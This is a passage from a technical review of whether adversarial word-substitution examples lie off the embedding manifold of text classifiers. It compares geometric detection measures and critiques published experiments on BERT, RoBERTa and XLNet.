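Robinson and colleagues predict that a prompt containing an irregular token will get less stable responses than an equivalent prompt without one, but they leave testing this to future experiments. If the prediction held, it would suggest a way that word substitutions could cause errors even when the altered text stays in the natural set.

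### A region of high density

Later work has mostly responded by assuming less. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) treats Robinson and colleagues' result as a critique of assuming a smooth global manifold, and requires only enough local regularity to sort prompts into neighbourhoods. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) assumes that token embeddings within each small neighbourhood of related meanings lie close to one or a few smooth manifolds.

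The descriptive reading of the conjecture can do with less still, namely a region where natural embeddings are common. Let $p(z)$ be a smoothed estimate of how densely the embeddings of natural texts fill the space around a vector $z$, and define

$$\mathcal{H}_c = \{z : p(z) \ge c\},$$

with the threshold $c$ chosen so that 95% of new natural texts fall inside. If 40% of adversarial texts fell outside, against 5% of natural ones, the descriptive reading would hold. The region could have several pieces, sharp corners or a dimension that varies from place to place.

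The choice of natural texts matters more under this definition. A region fitted to film reviews might exclude most tweets, so a fair comparison needs natural and adversarial texts from the same source. Even then, some natural texts will lie outside the region. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* suggests that memorized training examples may lie outside it as isolated clusters or spikes.

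In high dimensions, density can also be a poor guide to where most points lie. If points are normally distributed in 768 independent dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly every point lies about 28 units from it. An attack that moved an embedding to the centre would put it where natural texts almost never land, but $\mathcal{H}_c$ would still include it. The centre would even be closer to typical points than they are to each other, for the same reason that short vectors are close to most tokens. This problem would be much smaller if embeddings really varied in only ten or so dimensions.

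Two other parts of the conjecture require more than a region of high density. The codimension argument for why models fail requires the set of natural embeddings to be thin in most directions, because a small perturbation can leave a thick region in fewer directions. Correcting an adversarial embedding by projecting it onto the region requires the nearest point there to be unique and have the right label. This is less likely if the region bends sharply or if parts with different labels are close together.

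## How to measure an embedding's distance from the manifold

Researchers approximate the manifold using clean embeddings, then measure an embedding's distance from that approximation. The approximation can be a flat surface, a set of points, a probability density or a neural network. The choice matters because two approximations can rank the same embeddings in opposite orders.

For example, suppose an embedding has only two coordinates, and clean embeddings follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance of 4 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. The standard deviations are 2 and 0.1, so the clean points form a thin horizontal streak, and we take the first axis as the manifold. A new embedding $a = (2, 0.5)$ lies above a dense part of the streak, while another, $b = (6, 0)$, lies on the first axis but farther out along it than 99.7% of clean points.

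### Residuals and nearest neighbours

Principal component analysis (PCA) gives the simplest stand-in, a flat surface along the directions in which clean embeddings vary most. If $\mu$ is the mean clean embedding and the columns of $U_k$ are the top $k$ directions, the residual is the part of an embedding $z$ that those directions cannot reproduce:

$$e_k(z) = (z - \mu) - U_k U_k^\top (z - \mu)$$

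With $k = 1$, the length of the residual is 0.5 for $a$ and 0 for $b$.

In *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024) use residuals to classify adversarial examples as on-manifold or off-manifold at each layer of a network. They keep the smallest number of directions that brings the reconstruction error of the clean data down to a threshold $\gamma$, and count an adversarial example as off-manifold if its own residual exceeds $\gamma$. Their formula sums the clean error over the whole dataset. Taken literally, this means a single adversarial embedding's residual would have to exceed those of all the clean embeddings combined, so they presumably meant an average.

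They also normalize each layer's outputs to zero mean and unit variance first. In the example, normalizing each coordinate separately would turn $a$ into $(1, 5)$ and $b$ into $(3, 0)$. The clean cloud would then be round, with no thin direction for PCA to find. In real embeddings the thin directions rarely line up with single coordinates, so rescaling should distort the data less, but it can still change which directions count as the manifold.

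A flat surface can also approximate a curved manifold poorly. If clean embeddings lay on a circle, PCA would need two dimensions to reproduce them. The centre of the circle would then have a residual of zero, although no clean embedding is near it.

Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this problem because it assumes nothing about the manifold's shape. If $r_i(z)$ is the distance from $z$ to its $i$-th nearest clean embedding, the score is the average

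$$d_k(z) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i(z).$$

The nearest-neighbour method needs a sample that covers the manifold well. With 1,000 clean points in the example, the tenth nearest neighbour would typically be about 0.4 away from $a$ and 1.4 away from $b$. The method therefore ranks $b$ as farther from the clean data than $a$, which is the opposite of the ranking from the residuals. A larger sample reduces the distances, but slowly if the manifold has many dimensions. Halving them on a $d$-dimensional manifold takes about $2^d$ times as many points, or 1,024 times as many for $d = 10$.

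*Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations* (Liu, Dras and Zhang, 2022) measures how far a text's embedding is from that of the nearest training text with the same predicted label. The method assumes that texts with the same predicted label lie on one submanifold. An attack moves a text to another submanifold, where it should be an outlier, and so farther from its nearest neighbour than the original text was from its own.

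But this distance also depends on where the decision boundary is. An attack that stops once the label flips leaves a formerly positive review just inside the negative region, where negative training reviews may be scarce. Its nearest negative neighbour could be far away even if the review lay on a manifold joining the two classes. A genuine but lukewarm review near the boundary would have a large distance for the same reason.

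Liu, Dras and Zhang had doubts about using a single distance for text, because embeddings capture meaning imperfectly and attackers usually edit words rather than vectors. So they computed the distance with several language models and trained a classifier on the results. Training the classifier requires examples of attacked texts, which a plain distance threshold does not.

### Mahalanobis distance

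Half a unit is a large move along the second axis of the example and a small one along the first. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account by measuring each displacement in standard deviations of the clean data. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the clean embeddings,

$$m(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}.$$

For the two points,

$$m(a) = \sqrt{\frac{2^2}{4} + \frac{0.5^2}{0.01}} = \sqrt{26} \approx 5.1, \qquad m(b) = \sqrt{\frac{6^2}{4}} = 3.$$

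The Mahalanobis distance and the residual both put $a$ farther out than $b$. Only about 1% of clean points have a Mahalanobis distance above 3, so $b$ is also unusual by this measure, though not by the residual.

$\Sigma$ is hard to estimate because, for embeddings with 768 coordinates, it contains 295,296 variances and covariances. In *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) fitted a normal distribution to each class of training texts, using the embeddings of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. The smallest variances they found were around $10^{-12}$, which corresponds to a standard deviation of one millionth. An embedding just 0.001 from the mean in such a direction would be 1,000 standard deviations away. With variances this small, estimation error can easily outweigh any real effect of an attack on the measured distance.

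To deal with this, Yoo and colleagues first reduced the embeddings to 100 components with kernel PCA, a version of PCA that can follow curved patterns. They then used a technique called minimum covariance determinant, which estimates the covariance from the most tightly clustered subset of training texts so that outliers don't distort it. For TextFooler attacks on BERT, the AUC rose from 94.5% to 97.7% on long film reviews, and from 79.8% to 87.7% on short ones.

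It's odd that kernel PCA helped if adversarial embeddings leave the manifold through its thin directions, because ordinary PCA would discard those directions, where the data vary little. The improvement suggests that much of the signal lies in unusual positions within the main directions of variation, or that the thin directions were too noisy to use. But this inference is less certain for kernel PCA, because its curved components can also vary with a point's distance from the data.

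### Kernel density and normalizing flows

Density measures ask how common clean embeddings are around a point. Kernel density estimation places a small bump on each of $n$ clean embeddings $z_j$ and adds up the bumps:

$$\hat p(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} K_\sigma(z - z_j), \qquad K_\sigma(u) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\|u\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets the width of the bumps, and changing it can reverse which point has the higher estimated density. In the example, smoothing adds $\sigma^2$ on average to each variance of the clean cloud. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the estimated density is about ten times higher at $b$ than at $a$. With $\sigma = 1$, it is about 22 times higher at $a$, because the wide bumps blur the thin streak into a thick band.

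A very small bandwidth turns the density into a nearest-neighbour measure. With $\sigma = 0.1$, a clean point at a distance of 1.0 contributes about 36,000 times as much as one at 1.1. A very large bandwidth ranks points almost entirely by their distance from the mean. No single setting between these extremes is always right. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) tuned the bandwidth for detecting adversarial images and found that the best value was 3.79 for handwritten digits and 0.26 for CIFAR-10 photographs.

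A normalizing flow learns the density with a neural network. It starts with points from a normal distribution, whose density $p_0$ has a simple formula, and moves them along a velocity field $v$ until they resemble clean embeddings. To find the density at $z$, one follows the flow backwards to its starting point $z_0$ and keeps track of how much the surrounding space expanded on the way. If a flow in one dimension simply doubled every length, the same points would occupy twice the space, so the density would halve and its logarithm would fall by about 0.69. In the flow that Dang and Ma (2025), in *Breaking the Adversarial Robustness-Performance Trade-off in Text Classification via Manifold Purification*, trained on text embeddings, the log-likelihood is

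$$\log p(z) = \log p_0(z_0) - \int_{t_0}^{t_1} \mathrm{div}_G\, v(z(t), t)\, dt,$$

where the divergence $\mathrm{div}_G\, v$ is the rate at which the flow expands volumes. They flag an embedding as adversarial if its log-likelihood is below a threshold, which they set on separate validation data to give a chosen rate of false alarms.

The subscript $G$ stands for a learned geometry, in which the length of a small step depends on its location in the space. Density is an amount per unit of volume, so a different geometry would give the same embedding a different likelihood. Dang and Ma describe the flow as a model of clean data, but one term in its training loss compares the classifier's output on clean embeddings with its output on attacked embeddings after correction. Any gap in likelihood between clean and attacked texts could therefore come partly from this training.

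Likelihood is also a poor measure of distance from a manifold with no thickness. If the variance along the second axis of the example shrank to zero, the density would grow without limit on the line and fall to zero everywhere else. A fixed threshold would then test only whether a point is on the line. In practice, normalizing flows avoid this by modeling the manifold as slightly thick, and that thickness affects how unlikely a point just off the manifold appears.

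### Local intrinsic dimensionality

The measures so far depend on how far away the clean embeddings are or how densely they lie. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) depends on how quickly their number grows as one looks farther from a point, which Robinson and colleagues' test also measured. If $F(r)$ is the probability that a random clean embedding lies within a distance $r$ of the point, LID is the exponent of $r$ in this growth, taken as the radius shrinks to zero:

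$$\mathrm{LID} = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}, \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(z) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log\frac{r_i(z)}{r_k(z)}\right)^{-1}$$

The formula on the right is the usual estimate from the distances to the $k$ nearest neighbours. If an embedding has four neighbours at distances 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, the logarithms of the ratios of each distance to the largest are −0.693, −0.357, −0.105 and 0. Their average is −0.289, and the estimate is about 3.5. If another embedding has neighbours at 0.9, 0.95, 0.98 and 1.0, the average is −0.044 and the estimate is about 22.6. The second estimate is higher because the nearer neighbours are almost as far away as the farthest one, as they are in a high-dimensional space.

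Ma and colleagues introduced LID as a way to detect adversarial images that density measures miss. In a constructed example, a normal point and an adversarial one have the same number of neighbours within a fixed radius, the same average neighbour distance and the same kernel density. The estimated LID is 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

They argue that because an attacker can change every pixel, the altered image should lie in a region with far more dimensions than the manifold. Its neighbours should also come from several submanifolds, which together span more dimensions than any one of them.

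To test this, they estimated LID at every layer of an image classifier, typically using the 20 nearest neighbours among 100 clean images. They then trained a logistic regression on these estimates to separate adversarial images from clean and noisy ones. The table compares LID with kernel density under two attacks, a one-step gradient attack and the Carlini-Wagner attack. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

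| Images | Density, one-step | LID, one-step | Density, Carlini-Wagner | LID, Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 78.1% | 96.9% | 95.2% | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.9% | 82.4% | 91.4% | 98.9% |
| SVHN | 70.4% | 97.6% | 87.4% | 97.6% |

These are AUCs, where higher is better, so LID did better in every comparison. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained only on one-step attacks also had an AUC of 93.3% against the Carlini-Wagner attack.

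The comparison with noisy images makes this stronger evidence than a distance in pixel space would be. For CIFAR-10, LID in the network's final layer was almost the same for noisy and clean images, but clearly higher for adversarial ones. This gap appeared only in the last few layers, so LID was measuring how the classifier had processed the images more than where they lay among natural photographs.

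Ma and colleagues also tried an attack designed to keep LID low at one layer, and it failed on at least 95.7% of images. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an image's set of nearest neighbours changes abruptly as the image moves, so a gradient search may fail to find a low-LID adversarial image even if many exist.

The LID estimate can change with an embedding's distance from the manifold, even though multiplying every neighbour distance by ten leaves it unchanged. Suppose the embedding with neighbours at 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 lies on the same flat sheet as those neighbours, and is then moved two units straight off the sheet. By Pythagoras' theorem, the distances become 2.06, 2.12, 2.19 and 2.24, and the estimate rises from 3.5 to about 26. The neighbours haven't moved and the sheet has the same dimension as before. The estimate rose only because the neighbours are now all almost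 equally far from the embedding, much as unusually short vectors inflated the estimated dimension of token embeddings.

Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021), in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a more general version of this. They derived lower and upper bounds on the LID at a point's perturbed position, given its clean position and a clean reference point. The bounds, especially the lower one, rise with the size of the perturbation. A point can therefore have a high LID because it has moved a long way, even if it hasn't entered a region of higher dimension.

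For text, the result also depends on which points count as neighbours. Liu and colleagues, who adapted Ma and colleagues' detector, compare whole texts. They represent each text by the vector of its first token at each of BERT's 12 layers and train a classifier on the 12 estimates. *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) instead tried treating each word as a point and the other words in the same prompt as its neighbours. That version relied largely on conjunctions, articles and punctuation, and could not detect adversarial prompts.

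Even for whole texts, the estimate changes with the pool of neighbours. Dang and Ma report an average LID of 23.67 for clean texts of one class, 21.8 for the other and 23.74 for both together. The combined average couldn't exceed 23.67 if each text's estimate had stayed the same, so the estimates must have changed with the pool. A comparison of clean and attacked texts is fair only if both use the same clean neighbours.

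### A generator as the manifold

Nguyen and Luu measure distance to the outputs of a generative adversarial network, or GAN. It consists of two networks that train against each other. A generator $G$ turns a random latent vector $z$ into an artificial embedding, and a discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an embedding came from a real text. If $P_r$ and $P_g$ are the distributions of real and generated embeddings, the discriminator tries to raise the following quantity while the generator tries to lower it:

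$$V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim P_r}\left[\log D(t)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat t \sim P_g}\left[\log(1 - D(\hat t))\right]$$

After training, the set of all the generator's outputs serves as the manifold. Unlike a flat surface from PCA, it can curve.

An ordinary GAN draws $z$ from a normal distribution, which is a problem if the embeddings form separate clusters. The possible values of $z$ form a connected space, meaning one that isn't split into separate parts, and a continuous generator maps a connected space to a connected set. Suppose there is one latent variable and the clean embeddings cluster around −1 and 1 on a line. A generator that can produce both values can also produce every value between them, including zero. It can make these outputs rare by changing steeply between the clusters, but it can't rule them out.

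Errors at these bridges are especially harmful to a classifier's defence, because the decision boundary runs between clusters with different labels and a word-substitution attack stops just past it. An adversarial embedding could therefore lie close to a bridge, which would make its distance to the generator's outputs small and keep it near the boundary when projected. Dang and Ma's flow has the same limitation, because it also moves a single connected cloud continuously.

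Nguyen and Luu solve this with an InfoGAN, which adds a discrete code $c$ to the latent vector. The code takes one of $K$ values, and the generator can use each value for a separate piece of the manifold. To keep the generator from ignoring the code, an auxiliary network $Q$ tries to guess it from the generated embedding. The training objective rewards correct guesses:

$$L_I(G,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\,z}\left[\log Q(c \mid G(z,c))\right]$$

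$L_I$ plus the entropy of the code is a lower bound on the mutual information between the code and the embedding, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The gap between the bound and the mutual information depends on how far $Q$'s predicted probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero when they match.

A standard InfoGAN draws every code value equally often, but real clusters differ in size and nobody knows how many there are. Nguyen and Luu therefore learn the code's probabilities $r$ by minimizing

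$$L_P = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim P_r}\left[H(Q(c \mid t),\, r)\right],$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy, a measure of how badly $r$ predicts the codes that $Q$ assigns. The minimum is where $r$ matches the average assignment of real embeddings. If $Q$ assigns 70% of them to one piece and 30% to another, the probabilities move to 0.7 and 0.3, and the weight of an unused code drops to zero. The full objective combines the three parts, with $\lambda$ setting the weight of the guessing task:

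$$\min_{G,\,Q,\,r}\; \max_D \; V(D,G) - \lambda L_I(G,Q) + L_P$$

In practice, the learned prior's code probabilities kept their initial values in four of the nine models, because tuning selected a learning rate of zero for them. These four were all three BERT models and the RoBERTa model for film reviews.

The learned manifold's dimension is also unclear, because the main text defines $K$ as the number of code values and the appendix describes it as the dimension of $z$. For BERT on film reviews, the two settings were 50 and 40, so the manifold has either up to 50 pieces of at most 40 dimensions or up to 40 pieces of at most 50 dimensions. For RoBERTa they were 200 and 20, so each piece has at most either 20 or 200 dimensions, and 200 would be high for a manifold described as low-dimensional.

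To project an embedding $t$, the method first asks $Q$ which piece it belongs to. It then draws $k$ latent vectors at random and keeps the one whose output is closest to $t$:

$$\hat t = G(z^*, c_t), \qquad z^* = \arg\min_{z_1,\ldots,z_k} \|G(z_i, c_t) - t\|_2, \qquad d_G(t) = \|t - \hat t\|_2$$

Here $c_t$ is the code $Q$ picks for $t$. The classifier receives $\hat t$ in place of $t$, and $d_G$ is the distance Nguyen and Luu use to test the off-manifold conjecture.

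Random draws search the latent space only coarsely. With 20 latent dimensions, two draws are typically 6.3 apart, and even the closest of 1,000 draws to a given latent vector is nearly 4 away. The projection therefore only approximates the nearest point, and $d_G$ overestimates the distance to the generator's manifold. If $Q$ selects the wrong piece of the manifold, the overestimate grows, because the search covers only that piece.

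### When a smaller distance is no better

Nguyen and Luu compared the InfoGAN with a DCGAN, which has the same basic architecture but a connected latent space. The table gives the average distance between an embedding and its projection, and the accuracy on film reviews attacked with BERT-Attack.

| Model | Distance, InfoGAN | Distance, DCGAN | Accuracy under attack, InfoGAN | Accuracy under attack, DCGAN |
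|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 3.12 | 3.71 | 33.7% | 4.3% |
| RoBERTa | 17.68 | 19.64 | 51.6% | 2.9% |
| XLNet | 4.68 | 7.06 | 19.2% | 4.0% |

The InfoGAN had a smaller distance and much higher accuracy under attack than the DCGAN for every model, while clean accuracy hardly differed. This agrees with the argument about separate clusters. But a larger improvement in distance did not mean a larger improvement in accuracy. DCGAN's distance was only 11% larger than InfoGAN's for RoBERTa, where its accuracy fell the most, and 51% larger for XLNet, where it fell the least.

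Connectedness may not explain the whole difference either. InfoGAN's projection starts by choosing one piece, and a small shift in the embedding often won't change that choice. If most pieces contain texts of only one label, the choice of piece nearly determines the label. A fairer test would give a connected generator a similar discrete first step.

Nguyen and Luu also varied the number of candidates, $k$. Adding candidates can only reduce the distance to the closest one, yet accuracy under attack declined slightly once $k$ passed its best value. They suggest that a large sample includes latent vectors from improbable regions, whose outputs can be close to $t$ without lying on the true manifold.

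Another, simpler explanation could be that a coarse search helps, up to a point, because it replaces an unusual embedding with a more typical one. A projection removes an attack only if it fails to reproduce the change the attack made. If the generator could reproduce any vector and the search were perfect, every embedding would be its own projection, $d_G$ would be zero for every text, and the defence would do nothing.

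The third method compared is gradient descent, which starts from the same kind of random draws and adjusts each latent vector for ten steps to bring the output closer to $t$. The table gives BERT's accuracy under BERT-Attack on film reviews.

| Search | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Random draws only | 33.7% |
| Gradient descent, step size 1 | 26.5% |
| Gradient descent, step size 0.1 | 33.1% |
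| Gradient descent, step size 0.01 | 30.6% |
| Gradient descent, step size 0.001 | 31.2% |

Nguyen and Luu conclude that random draws work better, and give the same explanation as for large $k$. Only the result for a step size of 1 is convincing. Each accuracy comes from 1,000 reviews, so its standard error is about 1.5 points. Ten steps of size 0.001 should barely move the latent vector, yet accuracy differed by 2.5 points from the accuracy with random draws alone. Much of the variation between the other rows is therefore probably chance. The experiment does suggest that a more thorough search brings no benefit, which is surprising if a smaller $d_G$ always means a better projection.

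$d_G$ can't serve as an absolute distance from the manifold of natural texts, because it also depends on how well the generator learned the region around the embedding and how thoroughly the search covered that region. If the generator produces embeddings that no natural text has, $d_G$ can be too small. If it misses a kind of natural text, $d_G$ will be too large for every text of that kind.

The values also can't be compared across language models, because the models' embeddings may differ in length and spread. RoBERTa's average of 17.7 therefore doesn't mean that its embeddings lie six times farther from their manifold than BERT's. The generator's last layer also limits every coordinate to between −1 and 1. Unless Nguyen and Luu rescaled the embeddings beforehand, any coordinate outside that range adds to $d_G$, however good the generator is.

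Comparing clean and attacked texts within one model is safer, provided the generator was not trained on the clean texts. If both groups go through the same generator with the same $k$, a general error affects both, and only a difference between them needs explaining.

### Three meanings of "off-manifold"

Results for images show that the choice of measure matters in practice. *GeoDetect* applied four of the measures to the same attacked ImageNet photographs. These are the AUCs for attacks on the image embeddings of CLIP and ALBEF, and on ALBEF's fused embedding of image and text:

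| Model and attacked embedding | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis | Kernel density | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (convolutional), image | 99.7% | 96.6% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| ALBEF, image | 98.6% | 99.9% | 96.8% | 91.9% |
| ALBEF, fused | 51.9% | 81.4% | 66.8% | 78.8% |

In the last row, nearest neighbours did barely better than chance, while the Mahalanobis distance detected many of the attacks. We would expect this if the attack shifted embeddings slightly in directions where clean embeddings hardly vary. Such a shift adds little to the ordinary distance from a neighbour, but it can be many standard deviations of the clean embeddings in those directions. Someone who used only nearest neighbours would therefore conclude that these images had stayed with the clean data, even though many had left it as measured by the Mahalanobis distance.

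Both could be right, because "off-manifold" has at least three meanings. An embedding can lie off the surface that clean embeddings follow, as $a$ does. It can lie on that surface but in a sparse region, as $b$ does. Or it can lie where the data locally fill more dimensions, such as the point where a wire joins a sheet of paper, which may be neither off the surface nor sparse. Residuals and $d_G$ are meant to measure distance from the surface, neighbour distance and density respond mostly to sparseness, and LID is meant to measure local dimension. Mahalanobis distance combines distance from the surface and sparseness in one number.

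Papers sometimes define "on-manifold" in one way and measure it in another. Altinisik and colleagues define on-manifold samples as those in high-density regions, which would exclude $b$, but they approximate the manifold with principal directions, which gives $b$ a residual of zero. They estimate dimension with another method, TwoNN, which uses the ratio of each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. If the data have intrinsic dimension $I$, these ratios $\mu$ follow the density $I\mu^{-(I+1)}$, so they bunch closer to 1 as the dimension grows. TwoNN gives one dimension for a whole layer and can't be used to determine whether a particular embedding is on the manifold.

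The meaning also determines what a defender can do about an adversarial embedding. If it lies off a surface, the defender can move it to the nearest point on the surface. If it lies in a sparse region, the defender can move it towards higher density, though that would also shift rare but genuine texts such as $b$ and might change their labels. A high LID can only flag the embedding as suspicious, because it doesn't indicate where to move it.

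## The 2022 test on BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet

Nguyen and Luu tested the descriptive reading on IMDB, a dataset of 50,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet to classify the reviews and trained a separate InfoGAN on each model's embeddings. They then measured $d_G$, the distance from the generator's manifold, for test reviews that had not been used to train either the classifier or the generator.

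### Clean, attacked and randomly edited reviews

The test compared three versions of the reviews: the originals, adversarial versions made with BERT-Attack, and control versions with random synonyms swapped in. The control versions had the same share of words swapped as BERT-Attack changed on average. For all three models, the adversarial reviews were clearly farther from the manifold than the originals, while the control reviews were at nearly the same distance as the originals.

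BERT-Attack rarely failed, so the adversarial group was not limited to reviews that were unusually easy to attack. The three models had between 92% and 94% accuracy on clean reviews. On a sample of 1,000 reviews, the attack cut accuracy to 1.0% for BERT, 0.1% for RoBERTa and 1.4% for XLNet.

Using unseen reviews also made the comparison fairer. Zhou and Srikumar (2021) found in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* that fine-tuning makes the embeddings of training and test data diverge. Clean reviews from the training set might therefore have had small distances just because the models had been fine-tuned on them.

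The paper shows the distances only as plotted distributions, with no AUC or other separation score, so readers can't tell how much the groups overlap or how many clean reviews a distance threshold would flag. Nguyen and Luu ran this test on only one dataset and with one attack, although they also tested their defence on news items and Yelp reviews, and against PWWS and TextFooler.

Their choice of generator may have increased the gap. They tuned its settings by random search and discuss how those settings affect robustness. If they kept the generator that gave the best accuracy under attack, they probably favoured one that could not reproduce adversarial embeddings, which would make $d_G$ larger for those embeddings. This is an inference from the paper's appendix, which doesn't give the selection criterion. Choosing the generator using only clean reviews would rule out this effect.

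### What the random synonyms rule out

The random-swap control rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that replacing this many words with synonyms pushes any review off the manifold. It matches the number of edits but not how far they move the embedding, because BERT-Attack picks words that the classifier relies on, while random swaps mostly hit words that matter little to it.

Random and adversarial synonym swaps can differ greatly in effect even when the synonyms come from the same source. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, 2020) attacked a RoBERTa classifier that was 93.4% accurate on IMDB. Random swaps from WordNet lowered its accuracy to 87.3%, while PWWS, which also uses WordNet, lowered it to 41.0%. Most of the randomly edited reviews in Nguyen and Luu's control therefore probably kept their predicted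 label, and their embeddings may hardly have moved. The test would have given the same result if every large movement of an embedding raised $d_G$, whether or not it fooled the classifier.

Truncation may have weakened the control further. The models read at most 256 tokens of each review, but the average IMDB review has about 314 words, so at least 18% of a review that long was cut off. Masking a word in the cut text does not affect the output, so BERT-Attack would not prioritize changing it. Random swaps could fall there and have no effect, unless Nguyen and Luu shortened the reviews first.

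Both objections to the control are inferences from the experimental set-up, not published criticisms. A stronger control would use synonym swaps that keep the predicted label but move the embedding as far as the attack does.

### The gap between the classes

A more serious problem is that the attack must move a review from one class to the other, and fine-tuning tends to leave few embeddings between them. Zhou and Srikumar grouped BERT's embeddings into non-overlapping clusters, each with only one label. On a question classification task with 50 labels, fine-tuning reduced the number of clusters from 162 to 51. In four tasks that classify words or pairs of words, it also increased the distance from each label's cluster to its nearest neighbour. Zhou and Srikumar did not test sentiment, but fine-tuning on positive and negative reviews should have a similar effect.

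This example shows how such a gap could produce Nguyen and Luu's result. Suppose natural embeddings lie along a line, with negative reviews between −6 and −4, positive reviews between 4 and 6, and the decision boundary at 0. The estimated manifold consists of those two intervals.

- A clean positive review at 5 has a distance of zero.
- A random synonym swap moves it to 4.7, so its distance is still zero.
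- An attack that stops just past the boundary, at −0.1, leaves it 3.9 from the nearest stretch.

A genuine but lukewarm review at −0.1 would have the same distance of 3.9. An attack that continued to −5 would have a distance of zero, although it would have fooled the classifier more thoroughly.

In this example, the distance is large because the attack has to enter the gap to change the label, and stops there. The explanatory reading, that the classifier errs because the review has left the manifold, therefore gets the order of events wrong. The descriptive reading could still be true if "off-manifold" means "in a sparse region", but it would then apply equally to natural borderline reviews.

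The classifier's confidence roughly indicates how close a text is to the boundary. With a linear classifier and two labels, the distance from the boundary is proportional to the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability of the predicted label. The log-odds are 4.6 at 99% confidence and 0.4 at 60%, so a text classified with 99% confidence is about 11 times farther from the boundary than one classified with 60%.

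Applying this objection to $d_G$ is an inference. In *ADDMU*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) raised the same objection to detectors of adversarial texts and tested it.

### Adversarial texts far from the boundary

Yin and colleagues suspected that detectors were recognising borderline texts rather than adversarial ones as such. The adversarial texts that Yoo and colleagues' density detector caught tended to have a small gap between the probabilities of the top two labels, while those it missed had a larger gap.

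They therefore made far-boundary adversarial texts by continuing the search until the classifier gave the wrong label a probability of at least 90%, or 70% for a task with pairs of sentences. In one news item, an ordinary attack changed "company" to "firm" and stopped with the wrong label at 63%. The far-boundary version changed "announced" to "mentioned", "years" to "decades" and "center" to "centre", and reached 95%. Such texts were not much harder to find. TextFooler's success rate against BERT on short film reviews fell only from 95.1% to 94.8%. Human ratings of how well the attacks preserved meaning barely changed, although replacing "years" with "decades" clearly changes the meaning of that news item.

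The table gives AUCs for detecting TextFooler attacks on BERT. The confidence score flags a text when the classifier assigns a low probability to the label it predicts. It does not use any embedding.

| Texts | Density, ordinary attack | Density, far-boundary | Confidence, ordinary attack | Confidence, far-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | 86.5% | 81.5% | 88.0% | 81.9% |
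| News items (AG News) | 97.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 89.6% | 82.7% | 90.6% | 87.1% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 81.0% | 79.6% | 83.6% | 75.1% |

On ordinary attacks, the classifier's confidence alone did slightly better than density in all four rows. Yin and colleagues suggest that detectors which model each class separately may only be approximating that confidence. This seriously challenges the density results, because a text's apparent distance from natural texts might add little information beyond the classifier's confidence.

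Their further claim that existing detectors do worse than random guessing on far-boundary texts overstates the failure. They base it on F1, which combines the share of adversarial texts caught with the share of flagged texts that are adversarial. On short film reviews, the density detector's F1 fell from 72.8% to 45.0%, below the 50% they treat as random guessing. A detector would score 50% by flagging half of all texts at random, but this one was allowed to flag only 10% of clean texts, and random flagging at that rate gives an F1 of about 17%. The detector caught 31.9% of the far-boundary texts, roughly three times as many as random flagging would catch.

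The AUCs also stayed well above 50%, so moving the texts farther from the boundary did not make them look like clean ones. But the far-boundary texts were still closer to the boundary than most clean texts. The confidence score had an AUC of 75% to 92%, and it would have been near 50% if the model had been equally confident on both groups. Yin and colleagues chose their thresholds so that the average probability was about the same in both groups, but a few very uncertain clean texts can lower the clean average, and the model may be far more than 90% confident on many of the others. The log-odds are 2.2 at 90% and 6.9 at 99.9%, so a text from an attack that stops at 90% is only about a third as far from the boundary as a clean text at 99.9%. Some of the remaining separation could therefore come from the boundary.

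Yoo and colleagues had already tried a similar attack on IMDB with BERT and RoBERTa, which makes their experiment the closest to Nguyen and Luu's. They continued the search past the boundary until the text reached a set threshold. With TextFooler, the density detector's AUC fell from 97.7% to 94.7% for BERT and from 98.6% to 92.9% for RoBERTa. With PWWS, it fell to 92.4% for BERT and 92.0% for RoBERTa. These small drops are evidence against a pure boundary explanation, at least for long film reviews. However, Yoo and colleagues did not compare density with the classifier's confidence, so we can't tell how close to the boundary the texts remained.

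Far-boundary texts could also lie among the natural texts of the wrong class. *Adaptive Attack Detection in Text Classification* (2023) calls this a "pocket" within the wrong class's submanifold. It notes that detecting adversarial texts by their distance from the predicted class works well when they lie far from that class, less well when they lie close to both the class and the boundary, and worst when they lie in a pocket.

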